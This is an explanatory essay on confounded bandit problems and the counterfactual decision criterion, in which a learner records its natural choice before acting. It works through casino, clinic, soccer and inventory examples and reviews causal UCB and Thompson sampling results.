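A gap can also arise without anyone designing it to cause harm, as in Bareinboim and colleagues' example of doctors who prescribe an expensive drug to wealthier patients and avoid giving it to poorer ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients are wealthy, and that on the drug 80% of wealthy patients and 40% of poorer ones recover. The recovery rate would be 80% in the doctors' records and 60% in a trial, a larger gap than the greedy casino's.

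The doctors' choices look better than chance in that example, but an innocent gap can also run the other way. In a clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 survey, doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to the rest. None of the patients on A recover, but in a trial 40% would, a gap of 40 points. By the two-option formula, patients whom the doctors would put on B would recover (0.40 − 0 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 50% of the time on A, compared with 37.5% on B. Fewer of the younger patients recover because of the doctors' mistake, but the records and trial results could look the same if the doctors were doing it on purpose. To establish intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the casino's payout table and proof that its owners had studied their customers before writing it.

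## Should the learner follow its impulse or act against it?

It should do whichever pays better on the occasions when it has that impulse. In 2015, Bareinboim and colleagues turned this answer into a rule, now called the counterfactual decision criterion. The learner notices its natural choice i before acting on it, then takes

the x that maximizes E[Y_x | i].

An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the x that maximizes E[Y | do(x)], which is a single number for each option, regardless of what the learner felt like doing. The 2015 paper called the new rule the "regret decision criterion". Regret has roughly its everyday sense here, except that the learner asks whether another choice would turn out better before acting, while people usually ask afterwards.

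In the greedy casino, the rule has gamblers switch every time. They then win 45% of the time, compared with 15% if they follow their impulse and 30% if they ignore it. (A worked example in the 2026 survey by Bareinboim and colleagues gives 0.15 for the last figure, but the survey's own table gives 0.30.)

Acting against the impulse is right in the casino because of how the casino pays out, but elsewhere the same rule can favour following the impulse. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) describes a soccer player near the goal who shoots only when healthy. Half the players are healthy. A healthy player who shoots scores only when the goalkeeper is injured, which is half the time, and an injured player never scores. To extend their example, suppose that a pass leads to a goal 10% of the time, whether the player making it is healthy or injured.

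| Natural choice | Chance of a goal from shooting | Chance of a goal from passing |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | **50%** | 10% |
| Pass | 0% | **10%** |

The player should now follow the impulse every time, which leads to a goal (50% + 10%) / 2 = 30% of the time. A coach who ran a randomized trial would find that shots lead to a goal 25% of the time and passes 10%, so ordering a shot every time would do worse than following the impulse. A player who had learned in the casino always to act against the impulse would score only 5% of the time.

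### Why using the impulse cannot hurt

The best policy that uses the natural choice is never worse than the best policy that ignores it. Let x\* be the option with the highest randomized win rate. A learner that ignores its impulse can do no better on average than to take x\* every time, since mixing in other options can't raise the average. A learner that takes its impulse into account can also choose x\* every time, so it can do at least as well.

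Now look only at the occasions when the natural choice is i. Taking x\* earns E[Y_x\* | i] on those occasions. The criterion earns the largest of the values E[Y_x | i], which can't be smaller, because x\* is one of the options it covers. Weighting each natural choice by how often it occurs gives

Σᵢ P(i) · maxₓ E[Y_x | i] ≥ Σᵢ P(i) · E[Y_x\* | i] = E[Y | do(x\*)].

The last step is the averaging equation from the previous section. Replacing x\* with i in the middle term shows that the criterion is also never worse than following every impulse.

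Bareinboim and colleagues prove the theorem by comparing two sets of policies. A policy that ignores the impulse acts the same way for every impulse i, so it is a special case of the policies that can depend on i. The best policy in the larger set is therefore at least as good as the best one that ignores the impulse.

According to the survey, in some bandit problem any learner that ignores its impulse earns at least half a reward less per round than it could by taking the impulse into account. The survey cites the greedy casino as an example, but the shortfall there is only 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. It would be one half if the preferred machine never paid and the other always did, because switching would win every time, while playing either machine regardless of impulse would win half the time.

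The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the intent-specific rewards and that the payout rule stays fixed. A learner that still has to estimate these rewards could do worse for a while than one that ignores its intent, because in the four-machine casino it must estimate 16 averages instead of 4. The theorem also doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to the new policy.

### When the impulse adds nothing

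The two policies earn the same expected reward when the same option is best, or tied for best, whatever the learner's natural choice. This happens, for example, when no unmeasured factor influences both the choice and the reward. E[Y_x | i] then equals E[Y | do(x)] for every i, so the learner can ignore its impulse.

Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives a way to check for this on a causal graph. Skalnes redraws the graph with two nodes for the action, one for the natural choice (the impulse) and one for the action taken. The natural choice keeps its incoming arrows, but its only outgoing arrow leads to the action taken. The action taken gets the original action's outgoing arrows. Skalnes calls the result a "conditional twin" and proves that a policy that uses the impulse in the original graph corresponds to an ordinary policy in the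 twin that takes the natural choice as input.

In the twin, seeing the natural choice can help the learner only if that choice is still connected to the reward. When the learner disregards its natural choice, the arrow from that choice to the action taken disappears. In the casino, the natural choice and the payout remain connected through drink and lights, which influence both. If drink and lights did not affect the payout, or did not affect which machine people wanted, this connection would disappear too. The natural choice would then be "d-separated" from the reward, meaning that no path in the graph could carry information between them. Skalnes shows that the counterfactual policy has no advantage in that case.

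A connection in the graph shows only that an advantage is possible, not that one exists. Skalnes gives the example of a reward that has an arrow from the natural choice but always equals 1.

A less artificial example is the clinic from Park and Lee's paper, where doctors choose the treatment by age. Half of the younger patients would recover on treatment A, and none of the oldest fifth would recover on either treatment. The doctors' impulse therefore strongly predicts a patient's chances, but A is at least as good as B for everyone. Using the impulse gives a recovery rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%, the same as giving everybody A, because the criterion gains something only when the impulse changes which option is best.

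### Which thought counts as the natural choice?

A gambler may start towards M1, switch to M2, and hesitate again before reaching for a lever. Bareinboim and colleagues describe deliberation as a chain of such intentions and count only the last one before the action. The procedure is to interrupt the agent just before it acts, record what it was about to do, and then apply the criterion.

The survey treats the final decision as the impulse because it represents the agent's natural tendency, however the agent reached it. A practical reason is that records of free play show which machine people played, but not which others they considered along the way. The consistency axiom equates the observed win rate on x with E[Y_x | i = x] only if i is the machine the person would have played without the interruption.

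A learner can earn less if it uses an earlier thought in place of its final one. Suppose the greedy casino sets its payouts by the machine each gambler is finally about to play, and one gambler in five had a different machine in mind at first. Gamblers who always went against their first thought would win 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39% of the time, instead of the 45% they would win by going against their final one. Earlier thoughts could still be useful in addition to the final one, and by the argument above they couldn't hurt a learner that knew how they related to its payouts.

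The criterion applies only to the gambler's first impulse, so a gambler who is drawn to M1 and decides to switch to M2 should not then treat M2 as the natural choice and switch back. In the survey's equations, the person's ordinary habits first produce the impulse i, the policy then turns i into the final choice x, and the machine pays according to x and the unmeasured factors. Deciding to switch doesn't change the gambler's sobriety or the lights. The gambler is still in one of the situations that lead to M1, so switching back would win 15% of the time.

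The choice is harder for someone who has practised switching for so long that they reach for the other machine without thinking. Their impulse to play M1 may no longer arise in the same situations as before, so they would have to estimate the rewards for each intent again.

All of this assumes that someone can observe the intention. A reviewer of the 2015 paper called that assumption quite strong. Bareinboim and colleagues replied that it is mild in many settings, since one can stop a reasoning agent before it carries out its choice. Skalnes gives an example in which a computer in a car's steering wheel senses which way the driver is turning and makes the final decision. It needs to sense the turn accurately, and the road conditions must not change between the driver's decision and the computer's. The second requirement also applies to the casino, because if the lights changed while the gambler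 was thinking, the original impulse would be evidence about the earlier conditions.

### Is this an ordinary contextual bandit?

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice. For example, a website might know a visitor's country before it picks an advertisement. When there are only a few possible contexts, the learner can run a separate copy of an ordinary bandit algorithm for each one. If the context is the gambler's natural choice, the copy for M1 learns which machine pays best when the gambler is drawn to M1, and the copy for M2 does the same for M2. This procedure implements the counterfactual decision criterion, apparently without any causal theory.

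The same reviewer raised this objection in 2015, writing that if the intention is measurable, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. Bareinboim and colleagues agreed in their reply that contextual algorithms can solve the problem with intent as the context, and called this the essence of their proposal. The modified version of UCB in the 2026 survey works this way, running a separate copy of UCB for each natural choice. So once a learner knows i, the causal account gives it no better decision rule than a competent contextual learner would find.

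Another reviewer suggested the even simpler step of renaming the two machines "intuition" and "counter-intuition" and letting a standard algorithm discover that the second pays more. This would work in the greedy casino, but not in a plain one. Suppose M1 pays everyone 60% of the time, M2 pays everyone 40%, and half the gamblers are drawn to each. Following intuition and opposing it would both win 50% of the time, so the algorithm would never learn that M1 is better. The criterion avoids this because it compares M1 with M2 within each group of gamblers, and M1 comes out ahead in both.

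Bareinboim and colleagues still argue in their survey that the natural choice differs from an ordinary context. The natural choice becomes an action only when people act freely, because random assignment overrides it, whereas a visitor's country is the same whether the website or a coin picks the advertisement. The learner also needs a special procedure to obtain the natural choice, because a standard online algorithm assigns an action without ever observing what the agent was about to do.

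Both points are correct, but they concern where the context comes from, and the objection is about what the learner does with it afterwards.

**Choosing a context.** The causal account also gives a reason to pick the impulse over other things the learner could observe. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Bareinboim and colleagues say that not every variable is equally legitimate for dealing with confounding, but that the agent's natural choice is. The difference is clearest when a learner uses old records. Take the casino with "paradoxical switching", and suppose a learner can see the lights but not who is drunk. When the lights are off, the win rates are:

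| Data | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor records with the lights off | 40% | 20% |
| Randomized trial with the lights off | 35% | 40% |

A learner that sorted the floor records by whether the lights were on would conclude that M1 is the better machine when they are off. M2 is better on average, but the records don't show this because sober gamblers choose M1 and drunk ones choose M2. The lights are a good context if the learner runs its own randomized trial instead of relying on the records.

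The natural choice doesn't have this problem. Any unmeasured factors can affect the ordinary choice only through i. If the learner then picks x using only i and chance, its pick contains no further information about those factors, so it can compare the options fairly within each group.

A contextual learner that doesn't use the consistency axiom has no obvious use for the floor records, because they don't list intentions separately. The axiom lets the learner treat each recorded action as the intention too, so the records give the average reward for following each impulse. That is two of the four averages needed with two machines, and four of the sixteen needed with four machines. With two machines, a randomized trial supplies the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues emphasized in their reply that a learner with two options needs a record only of past actions, not of past intentions. It must still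 notice its present intention to apply what it has learned.

Part of the 2015 paper's evidence also reflects the value of old data. In its simulations, the causal learner did better than a learner that treated the impulse as plain context, but only the causal learner started with the floor records. The first reviewer asked why, and suspected that the contextual learner would have done at least as well with the same data. The comparison is good evidence for reusing the records, but it doesn't show that the two learners would differ if both had them.

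### Can a learner be unaware of its own reasons?

A third reviewer remarked that ordinary Thompson sampling is already a causal method, since it tries to maximize reward under do(x). Schulte and Poupart argue more generally that when an agent learns online, from its own actions and their results, the plain averages in its records are already causal effects.

Their argument starts from the agent's inputs. The policy that gathers the data and the policy that the agent is learning belong to the same agent, so both use the same observations. The agent can therefore see everything that causes its actions, apart from any private randomness. A factor that influenced both the action and the reward would have to be among those observations, so no hidden confounder remains. In symbols, if o includes all the shared causes, then

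E[Y_x | o, i] = E[Y | o, do(x)] = E[Y | o, x].

The first equality makes the counterfactual decision criterion redundant because i drops out. A soccer player who knows they are healthy learns nothing more from noticing that they feel like shooting.

The coach, by contrast, works from match records that don't mention health. In those records, players who shoot from close range score half the time. If the coach ordered randomly chosen players to shoot, a quarter of the shots would go in. Players who had decided not to shoot would never score if ordered to, because they are injured. Schulte and Poupart conclude that causal models are most useful in this kind of offline learning, where the learner studies someone else's actions without seeing everything that person saw.

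(They make an exception for questions asked in hindsight, such as whether a shot would have scored given that a teammate scored a moment later. The later goal is new evidence about the goalkeeper, so the ordinary averages can't answer the question even for an online learner. The criterion doesn't need such answers, since the learner applies it before any result is known.)

The greedy casino seems to be a counterexample, since its gamblers learn from their own play and are still confounded. In discussing it, Schulte and Poupart accept that people may not know what causes their intentions, but say that this raises deep questions about free will and intentionality. They think a computer program is unlikely to have the same problem, because its interface defines its possible inputs and therefore the possible causes of its output.

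The mathematics on the two sides is compatible. Schulte and Poupart's result requires the learner to observe every shared cause, while the gambler in the casino example does not observe them all. The two sides disagree about how often real learners are like the gambler. The casino example's assumption is reasonable for people, because nobody knows everything that influences their choices. It can also hold without any mystery about free will, since a gambler may know they are drunk but not realize that it affects which machine they pick.

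Schulte and Poupart's argument is stronger when the learner is a program. A standard bandit algorithm chooses from its record of past rewards and perhaps a random number, so it has no impulse that could reveal whether the lights are blinking. In the 2015 simulations, the algorithm received the impulse each round from a formula that stood in for the gambler. A program could still lack a record of why it acted if the part that learns receives less information than the part that acts. For example, a robot might use camera images to steer its movements but log only the movements and the rewards.

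That possibility fits a later version of the argument, in which the danger arises when the learner could not itself execute the policy that produced the data (Schulte and Poupart, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, 2025). Their 2024 paper defines a policy as executable if its choices depend on nothing hidden from the learner. The gambler's own habit is not executable in this sense, even though the gambler carries it out every night. The habit depends on drink and lights, and a gambler who doesn't take them into account could not write it down as a rule and follow it deliberately.

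## How can a learner estimate what its impulse is worth?

Under the counterfactual decision criterion, a gambler should play the machine with the highest intent-specific reward, E[Y_x | i], but must first find out what those rewards are. The casino's floor records and the inspectors' trial are enough to calculate them for two machines but not for three or more, and many learners have no such records. In 2015 Bareinboim and colleagues proposed that the learner collect the missing data itself, by noting what it is about to do and then letting chance pick the action. They later called this counterfactual randomization.

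### Recording the impulse before overriding it

On each visit to the casino, the gambler does four things:

1. Approach the machines as usual, but stop just before pulling a lever.
2. Write down which machine they were about to play. This is the natural choice, i.
3. Flip a coin to pick a machine, and play it. This is the action taken, x.
4. Enter the result in a table, in the cell for that intention and that action.

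After 400 visits to the two-machine casino, the table would on average look like this:

| Natural choice | Played M1 | Played M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 15 wins in 100 | 45 wins in 100 |
| M2 | 45 wins in 100 | 15 wins in 100 |

The win rate in each cell estimates one intent-specific reward. The inspectors ran the same experiment without the second step, so they had only the column totals, 60 wins in 200 plays on each machine.

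The interruption has to come before the action, when the gambler has revealed an intended choice but can still play either machine. Once the gambler has pulled the lever on M1, nobody can find out what M2 would have paid on that pull. Sending another gambler to M2 doesn't help unless that person was also drawn to M1.

Forney and colleagues prove that the method works for any number of options. The reasoning fits on one line:

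E[Y | i, x] = E[Y_x | i, x] = E[Y_x | i].

The left side is the average reward in one cell of the table. The first equality is the consistency axiom, which states that someone who plays x gets what x pays them. The second holds because a coin flip picked x. Among people drawn to M1, those sent to M2 are just as likely to be drunk as those sent to M1, so knowing the result of the flip doesn't change the average. Neither step depends on the number of machines, so in the four-machine casino the learner can measure all twelve win rates that the averaging equations left unknown.

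The method needs a lot of data because K machines give K² cells. Getting 100 plays in every cell takes about 400 visits with two machines, 1,600 with four and 10,000 with ten, and more if some intentions are rare.

### From a trial to a running algorithm

The simplest algorithm in the 2026 survey by Bareinboim and colleagues is a counterfactual trial. For the first N rounds, the learner records its intention and then acts at random. After that, it notes its intention each round and takes the action with the highest average reward for that intention.

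Someone has to choose N in advance, and a trial that is too long or too short can lower the learner's reward. Each random round in the greedy casino yields 0.15 fewer wins on average than always opposing the impulse. But a short trial can give the wrong answer, and the learner never revisits it. If N is 40 and each cell gets ten plays, the worse machine has about a 7% chance of coming out ahead for each intention (counting half of the ties).

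Counterfactual UCB avoids this by never quite ending the trial. It runs a separate copy of UCB for each intention. When the natural choice is i, it gives each machine x the score

average reward in cell (i, x) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of plays in that cell, and it plays the machine with the highest score. The survey sets δ to m⁻⁴, where m is how many times the intention i has occurred so far, including now. The bonus then simplifies to √(2 log m / n), which is the ordinary UCB bonus with the clock running only when this intention comes up.

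Here is how this might go for a gambler on the first seven visits when they feel like playing M1. (Visits when they feel like playing M2 go to the other copy.) The results are made up but typical of machines that pay 15% and 45%.

| Visit | Score for M1 | Score for M2 | Machine played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | M1 | Loss |
| 2 | tried once | untried | M2 | Win |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.48 | M2 | Loss |
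| 4 | 1.67 | 1.68 | M2 | Loss |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.37 | M1 | Loss |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.43 | M2 | Win |
| 7 | 1.40 | 1.49 | M2 | … |

By visit 5, M2 has won one of its three plays and M1 has lost its only play. The gambler still goes back to M1, because one play is weak evidence and the bonus for M1 is large. After M1 loses again, its bonus shrinks and the gambler returns to M2. The gambler will keep checking M1, but less and less often.

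The survey proves that this algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most

C · K · √(T log T),

compared with the best policy that may use the impulse. C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so the result gives the rate of growth and not a number of lost wins. The proof adds up the copies. A copy that has run for m rounds has regret of at most about √(K · m · log T), and the total over K copies is largest when they share the rounds equally.

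Ordinary UCB has a bound that is smaller by a factor of √K, but against a weaker benchmark, the best single machine. The extra factor comes from learning each row separately, which doesn't help if the impulse turns out to be irrelevant. One reviewer of the 2015 paper pressed Bareinboim and colleagues on this case. In a plain casino where M1 is better for everyone, the learner has to discover this once for people drawn to M1 and again for people drawn to M2.

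### Starting from records of free play

A learner can save time if it already has records of what happened when people followed their impulse. The consistency axiom lets it enter those records in the cells where intention and action agree. If 1,000 gamblers chose M1 of their own accord and 150 won, the learner can enter 150 wins and 850 losses in the cell for "drawn to M1, played M1" before its first play.

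Causal Thompson sampling, the algorithm from the 2015 paper, starts this way. In each round it then does the following:

1. Note the natural choice.
2. Draw a plausible win rate for each machine, using only the row of the table for that natural choice.
3. Compare the current estimates for following and opposing the impulse, and multiply the draw for whichever is behind by 1 minus the gap between them.
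4. Play the machine with the higher result, and update its cell.

The third step, which ordinary Thompson sampling lacks, makes the learner commit sooner to the machine that is ahead. Once the estimates in the greedy casino are accurate, the gap is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, so the learner multiplies the draw for following its impulse by 0.70. This weighting could backfire if the better machine has an unlucky start, because the learner would then penalize that machine. Bareinboim and colleagues support the weighting with simulations but don't prove that it helps in general.

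They simulated three learners in both two-machine casinos for 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Regret here means the wins a learner misses compared with a player who can see the drink and the lights and always picks the better machine. In both casinos, that player does the same as one who always opposes the impulse.

| Learner | Mean regret in the greedy casino (standard deviation) | Mean regret in paradoxical switching (standard deviation) |
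|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 (14.09) | 83.56 (15.75) |
| Thompson sampling with the impulse as context | 11.03 (15.96) | 13.39 (17.15) |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 (15.39) | 4.71 (17.90) |

The 150.47 matches the expected loss of 0.15 wins per pull for a learner that ignores its impulse.

In the paradoxical-switching casino, the standard learner's loss of 83.56 wins implies that it played M1 in about a third of rounds. A learner that ignores its impulse wins 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2, while the best possible rate is again 45%. Over 1,000 plays, it would fall 100 wins short of the best possible total by always playing M1, and 75 short by always playing M2. The 2.5-point gap between M1 and M2 is hard to detect in that many plays, and detecting it would have saved the standard learner fewer than nine wins.

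Most of the improvement comes from the learner noticing its impulse. In the greedy casino, this recovers 139 of the 150 lost wins, and the floor records and the weighting together recover another ten. The second improvement is statistically significant (t = 14.52) but small compared with the random variation in the machines' payouts, which alone gives the number of wins in 1,000 plays a standard deviation of about 16.

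The greedy casino is also an easy test for the seeded learner. Each mistake there lowers expected wins by 0.30, so a regret of 0.94 corresponds to only about three mistakes in 1,000 rounds. The learner makes so few because it starts with the 15% win rate of its impulse and no information about the alternative. If it begins by treating all win rates as equally likely, as Thompson sampling usually does, its first draw for the untried machine beats 15% in 85% of cases, and the untried machine happens to be the right one. Paradoxical switching is a fairer test, because following an impulse to play M1 wins 40% of the time, compared with 15% in the greedy casino. The causal learner made about 27 mistakes there, against about 77 for the learner that had only the context.

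The 2026 survey repeats the experiment with UCB, again for 1,000 rounds and 1,000 repetitions in the greedy casino. Counterfactual UCB learned to oppose the impulse, while standard UCB's regret grew linearly.

### How much can ignoring the impulse cost?

Ignoring the impulse lowers a gambler's win rate less in the greedy casino than in one where the machine they are drawn to never pays and the other always does. There it lowers the win rate by 0.5, the most possible with two machines. Let V be the win rate of the best policy that uses the impulse. A player who ignores the impulse and picks at random from K machines chooses the same machine as that policy with probability 1/K, so they win at least V/K of the time. The shortfall is therefore at most V − V/K, which is at most 1 − 1/K because V can't exceed 1. This limit is 0.5 for two machines and 0.75 for four. A casino with four machines could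 reach it by paying only on the machine after the one each gambler is drawn to.

### Filling the table from three kinds of data

In the four-machine casino, floor records fill four of the sixteen cells. The inspectors' trial gives only the average of each machine's cells. Forney and colleagues worked out how a learner can use those averages as a constraint while it is still collecting its own data.

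Their first method, cross-intent learning, solves the averaging equation for one cell and plugs in the current estimates of the others. For machine x and people drawn to machine w,

E[Y_x | w] = (E[Y | do(x)] − Σ P(i) · E[Y_x | i]) / P(w),

where the sum runs over every intention i except w. Take machine 0 and gamblers drawn to machine 3, who would really win 60% of the time on it. The trial found 40% for machine 0, and the floor records give 20% for people drawn to it. Suppose the learner's own plays so far suggest 35% for people drawn to machine 1 (the truth is 30%) and 50% for people drawn to machine 2. A quarter of gamblers are drawn to each machine, so the estimate is

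(0.40 − 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.35 + 0.50)) / 0.25 = 0.55.

The learner gets a usable figure for a cell it may never have tried. The figure is 5 points too low because the estimate for another cell was 5 points too high.

The second method, cross-arm learning, brings in plays of a different machine under the same intention. The published formula looks complicated, but it can be rearranged into something simple: take the cross-intent estimate for machine 0, and multiply it by

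(what another machine has actually paid under this intention) / (the cross-intent estimate for that other machine).

If machine 1 has paid gamblers drawn to machine 3 at a rate of 55%, which is a tenth higher than its cross-intent estimate of 50%, the learner raises its 55% estimate for machine 0 by a tenth, to 60.5%. It repeats this with each of the other machines and averages the results.

This seems unlikely to help much. With exact figures the ratio is always 1, so plays of machine 1 give no information about how well machine 0 pays. They could correct an error in P(w), the share of gamblers drawn to machine 3, but the learner can estimate that share well just by counting intentions.

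Finally, the learner combines the two estimates with the plain average of its own plays in the cell, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. Estimates of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58 with variances of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 would get weights of 50, 100 and 50, for a combined estimate of 0.58. Forney and colleagues call their strategy a heuristic, which seems right. This weighting is the standard way to pool independent estimates, but these three share data. The variances are also rough. For cross-intent learning, the formula uses the average variance of the other three cells in the row or column it draws on, but in this casino those cells' errors add up, so the true variance is about three times as large.

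It still worked in their simulations. They compared a learner that had all three kinds of data with one that had only its own plays and the floor records, and repeated each 3,000-round run 1,000 times.

| Four-machine casino | Mean regret with floor records only | Mean regret with trial data as well |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy casino | 65.04 | 42.23 |
| Paradoxical switching | 64.70 | 36.91 |

The trial data cut regret by 35% in one casino and 43% in the other, and Forney and colleagues report that the advantage held across a wide range of other payout rates. Only one of the two learners had the trial data, so the comparison shows that such data are worth using. Because these experiments tested only the combination, they leave open whether this formula is the best way to use the data and whether cross-arm learning contributes anything.

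The gain from the trial data is also modest in absolute terms. A standard algorithm in the greedy casino misses 0.20 wins per pull, or about 600 over 3,000 rounds. A learner that notices its impulse and has the floor records misses 65. With the trial data as well, it misses 23 fewer, out of roughly 1,800 wins available.

### Records of other people's choices

Floor records usually describe other gamblers, and a learner that seeds its table with them is assuming that those people's impulses arise in the same way as its own. Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, give an example in which this would go wrong. Two physicians prescribe drugs A and B for the same condition, and in a randomized trial 70% of patients recover on either one. How well each drug works depends on two facts about the patient, who may be rich or poor and may or may not have asked for a particular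 drug. The first physician's habits respond to both facts. The second deliberately ignores requests and goes only by how well-off the patient seems. If each of them records intentions and then varies the drug, they get these recovery rates:

| Natural choice | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| First physician intends A | 70% | 70% |
| First physician intends B | 70% | 70% |
| Second physician intends A | 75% | 80% |
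| Second physician intends B | 65% | 60% |

The second physician should go against intuition every time, which raises the recovery rate to 72.5%. If the first physician used the second one's records, she would start with two estimates that are wrong for her: that her patients recover 75% of the time when she intends and gives A, and 60% of the time when she intends and gives B.

Each of the four kinds of patient does better on one drug than on the other, but the first physician's two intentions happen to group the patients so that these differences cancel. The entries in her own table are therefore all the same, and she might wrongly conclude that nothing hidden affects her patients.

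### Can anyone report an intention without changing it?

In all these simulations, a formula produces the impulse and the learner reads it without error. A real gambler has to stop, notice what they were about to do and report it honestly, and stopping might change the impulse.

Andrew Forney's doctoral dissertation at UCLA, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, tested the method on human subjects and in simulations. Its abstract reports that both supported the method but gives no effect sizes, so it provides less evidence than the simulations do about how much people gain.

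The learner can tolerate occasional mistakes in reporting its intentions. Its table then shows the average reward for each *reported* intention, which remains a sound guide as long as the learner keeps reporting the same way. Mistakes do make the rows more similar, which shrinks the advantage.

In a worse case, being asked makes people think, and the machine they name no longer depends on drink or lights. The win rates in all four cells of the greedy casino would then drift towards 30%. The gambler would see no sign of a trap and would win as often as someone who flips a coin, so asking would not be disastrous but would provide no defence. Seeding can make things worse. In the floor records of the paradoxical-switching casino, people who follow an impulse to play M1 win 40% of the time. If the reports have become meaningless, M1 really wins 35% of the time for people who name it, and M2 wins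 37.5%. A learner with many old records would keep choosing M1 whenever it named M1, until its own results outweighed those records.

The consistency axiom can be used to check reported intentions. People who say they were about to play M1, and whom the coin then sends to M1, should win as often as people who play M1 undisturbed, which is 15% of the time in the greedy casino. If they win 30% of the time, the interruption has broken the link between what people say and what they would have done. About 100 plays would be enough to detect this difference, which would then exceed three standard errors. The reported intentions should also split between the machines in the same proportions as ordinary choices. Failing either test is a good reason not to use the floor records, though reports that pass both may still be inaccurate.

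A gambler who knows that a coin flip will determine which machine they play has little reason to form a real intention, and may name any machine just to move on. One remedy is to honor the stated choice on half of the visits, chosen at random, and assign a machine at random on the rest. This gives gamblers a reason to state their real choice, and the estimates stay valid because chance alone still determines who plays which machine within each row.

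People may also misreport their own choices. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants sometimes don't point out that they received an option they didn't pick, and some go on to give reasons for picking it. There is evidence that they do notice but are reluctant to say so. Reluctance would be almost as bad as not noticing, since either one would put the wrong intention in the gambler's table. But participants in these experiments report a choice after making it, and it is probably easier to say which lever one's hand is moving towards.

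A program has a simpler option than describing its intention. It can store the choice it computes, and a separate component can read that choice and decide what to carry out. Asking a language model what it is about to do is riskier, because the question becomes part of the input that determines its next output. It would be safer to let the model produce its action as usual and intercept the action before it takes effect.

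## Does the defence work over many steps, or when a person and a machine decide together?

In many tasks, each choice changes the situation in which the learner makes the next one, unlike in the greedy casino, where one pull has no effect on the next. A shop that buys stock today has fuller shelves tomorrow, and a patient's second treatment depends on how the first one went. Researchers usually model such tasks as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The chances of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action.

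Bareinboim and colleagues add hidden factors to this model and call the result a Markov decision process with unobserved confounders. Three equations describe step t:

Xₜ ← f_X(Sₜ, Uₜ)

Yₜ ← f_Y(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ ← f_S(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)

The learner can see the state (S) but not the hidden factors (U), which influence the choice (X), the reward (Y) and the next state. Records of natural choices can therefore mislead a learner about both the reward an action brings and the state it leads to. The model also assumes that U takes a new random value at every step, independent of earlier values.

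### Adding the intention to the state

To fix this, the learner treats its natural choice as part of the state. It stops just before acting, notes the state s and its natural choice i, and then picks an action x. Because the hidden factors U are drawn anew at every step, earlier states and natural choices provide no further information about their current values. The pair (s, i) is all the learner needs to know about the past, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process that standard planning methods can solve.

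Many of these methods use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best way to continue. With the natural choice included, it becomes

Q(s, i, x) = E[Yₓ | s, i] + γ Σ P(s′, i′ | s, i, x) · max over x′ of Q(s′, i′, x′).

Q(s, i, x) is the total future reward from taking x now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first term on the right is the intent-specific reward in state s. The sum runs over every next state s′ and natural choice i′, weighted by the chance that they follow. A learner that intercepts its own intentions can estimate all of these from its records. The best policy that uses the intention is still never worse than the best one that uses the state alone.

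The action chosen by the single-decision rule can be worse once future rewards are counted. Suppose a shop earns 0.9 on a day when it goes against its manager's impulse but then has to close the next day, while following the impulse earns 0.5 and lets it stay open. The single-decision rule goes against the impulse because that earns more on the day. But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, following the impulse every day returns a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, while going against it whenever the shop is open returns 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7.

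### An inventory manager who is usually wrong

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the method with a store whose stock is either full (S = 1) or empty (S = 0). Each day a manager decides whether to buy more (X = 1) or not (X = 0). A hidden operating error (E) is present on 90% of days, and a hidden price swing (V) on 10%. The manager's choice and the day's profit follow

X ← S ⊕ E

Y ← S ⊕ X ⊕ E ⊕ V.

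With several terms, the result is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves Y = V, so a store that follows its manager makes a profit on only 10% of days. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is ten times the daily average:

| Policy | Chance of a profit each day | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the manager | 10% | 1 |
| Ignore the manager and go by the stock level | 82% | 8.2 |
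| Do the opposite of what the manager intends | 90% | 9 |

The best rule that ignores the manager is to buy when the store is full and not when it is empty. This is strange advice for a shop, but the hidden error is usually present and flips which decision pays. (In a later example, Bareinboim and colleagues name the opposite rule as the best one, but by their equations it would return only 1.8.)

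The manager's intention helps because, together with the stock level, it reveals whether the error is present. A machine that sees both can detect exactly when its usual rule would fail. So a manager who earns about an eighth as much as the machine can still raise the machine's return by almost 10%.

The example is an easy test of planning, because reversing the manager earns an average of 0.9 a day in every state. Following the manager once and then reversing forever returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so one mistake lowers the return by 0.8 and has no later effect. A harder test would include states that are difficult to escape.

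### Learning over repeated runs

The store's owner wouldn't know these equations and would have to learn from experience. For this, Bareinboim and colleagues adapt UCBVI, an algorithm that applies the idea of UCB to sequences of decisions. Counterfactual UCBVI counts what has followed each combination of state, intention and action. Before each run, it works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of every combination, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. At each step of the run, it observes the state, intercepts the intention and takes the action with the highest estimate for that state and intention.

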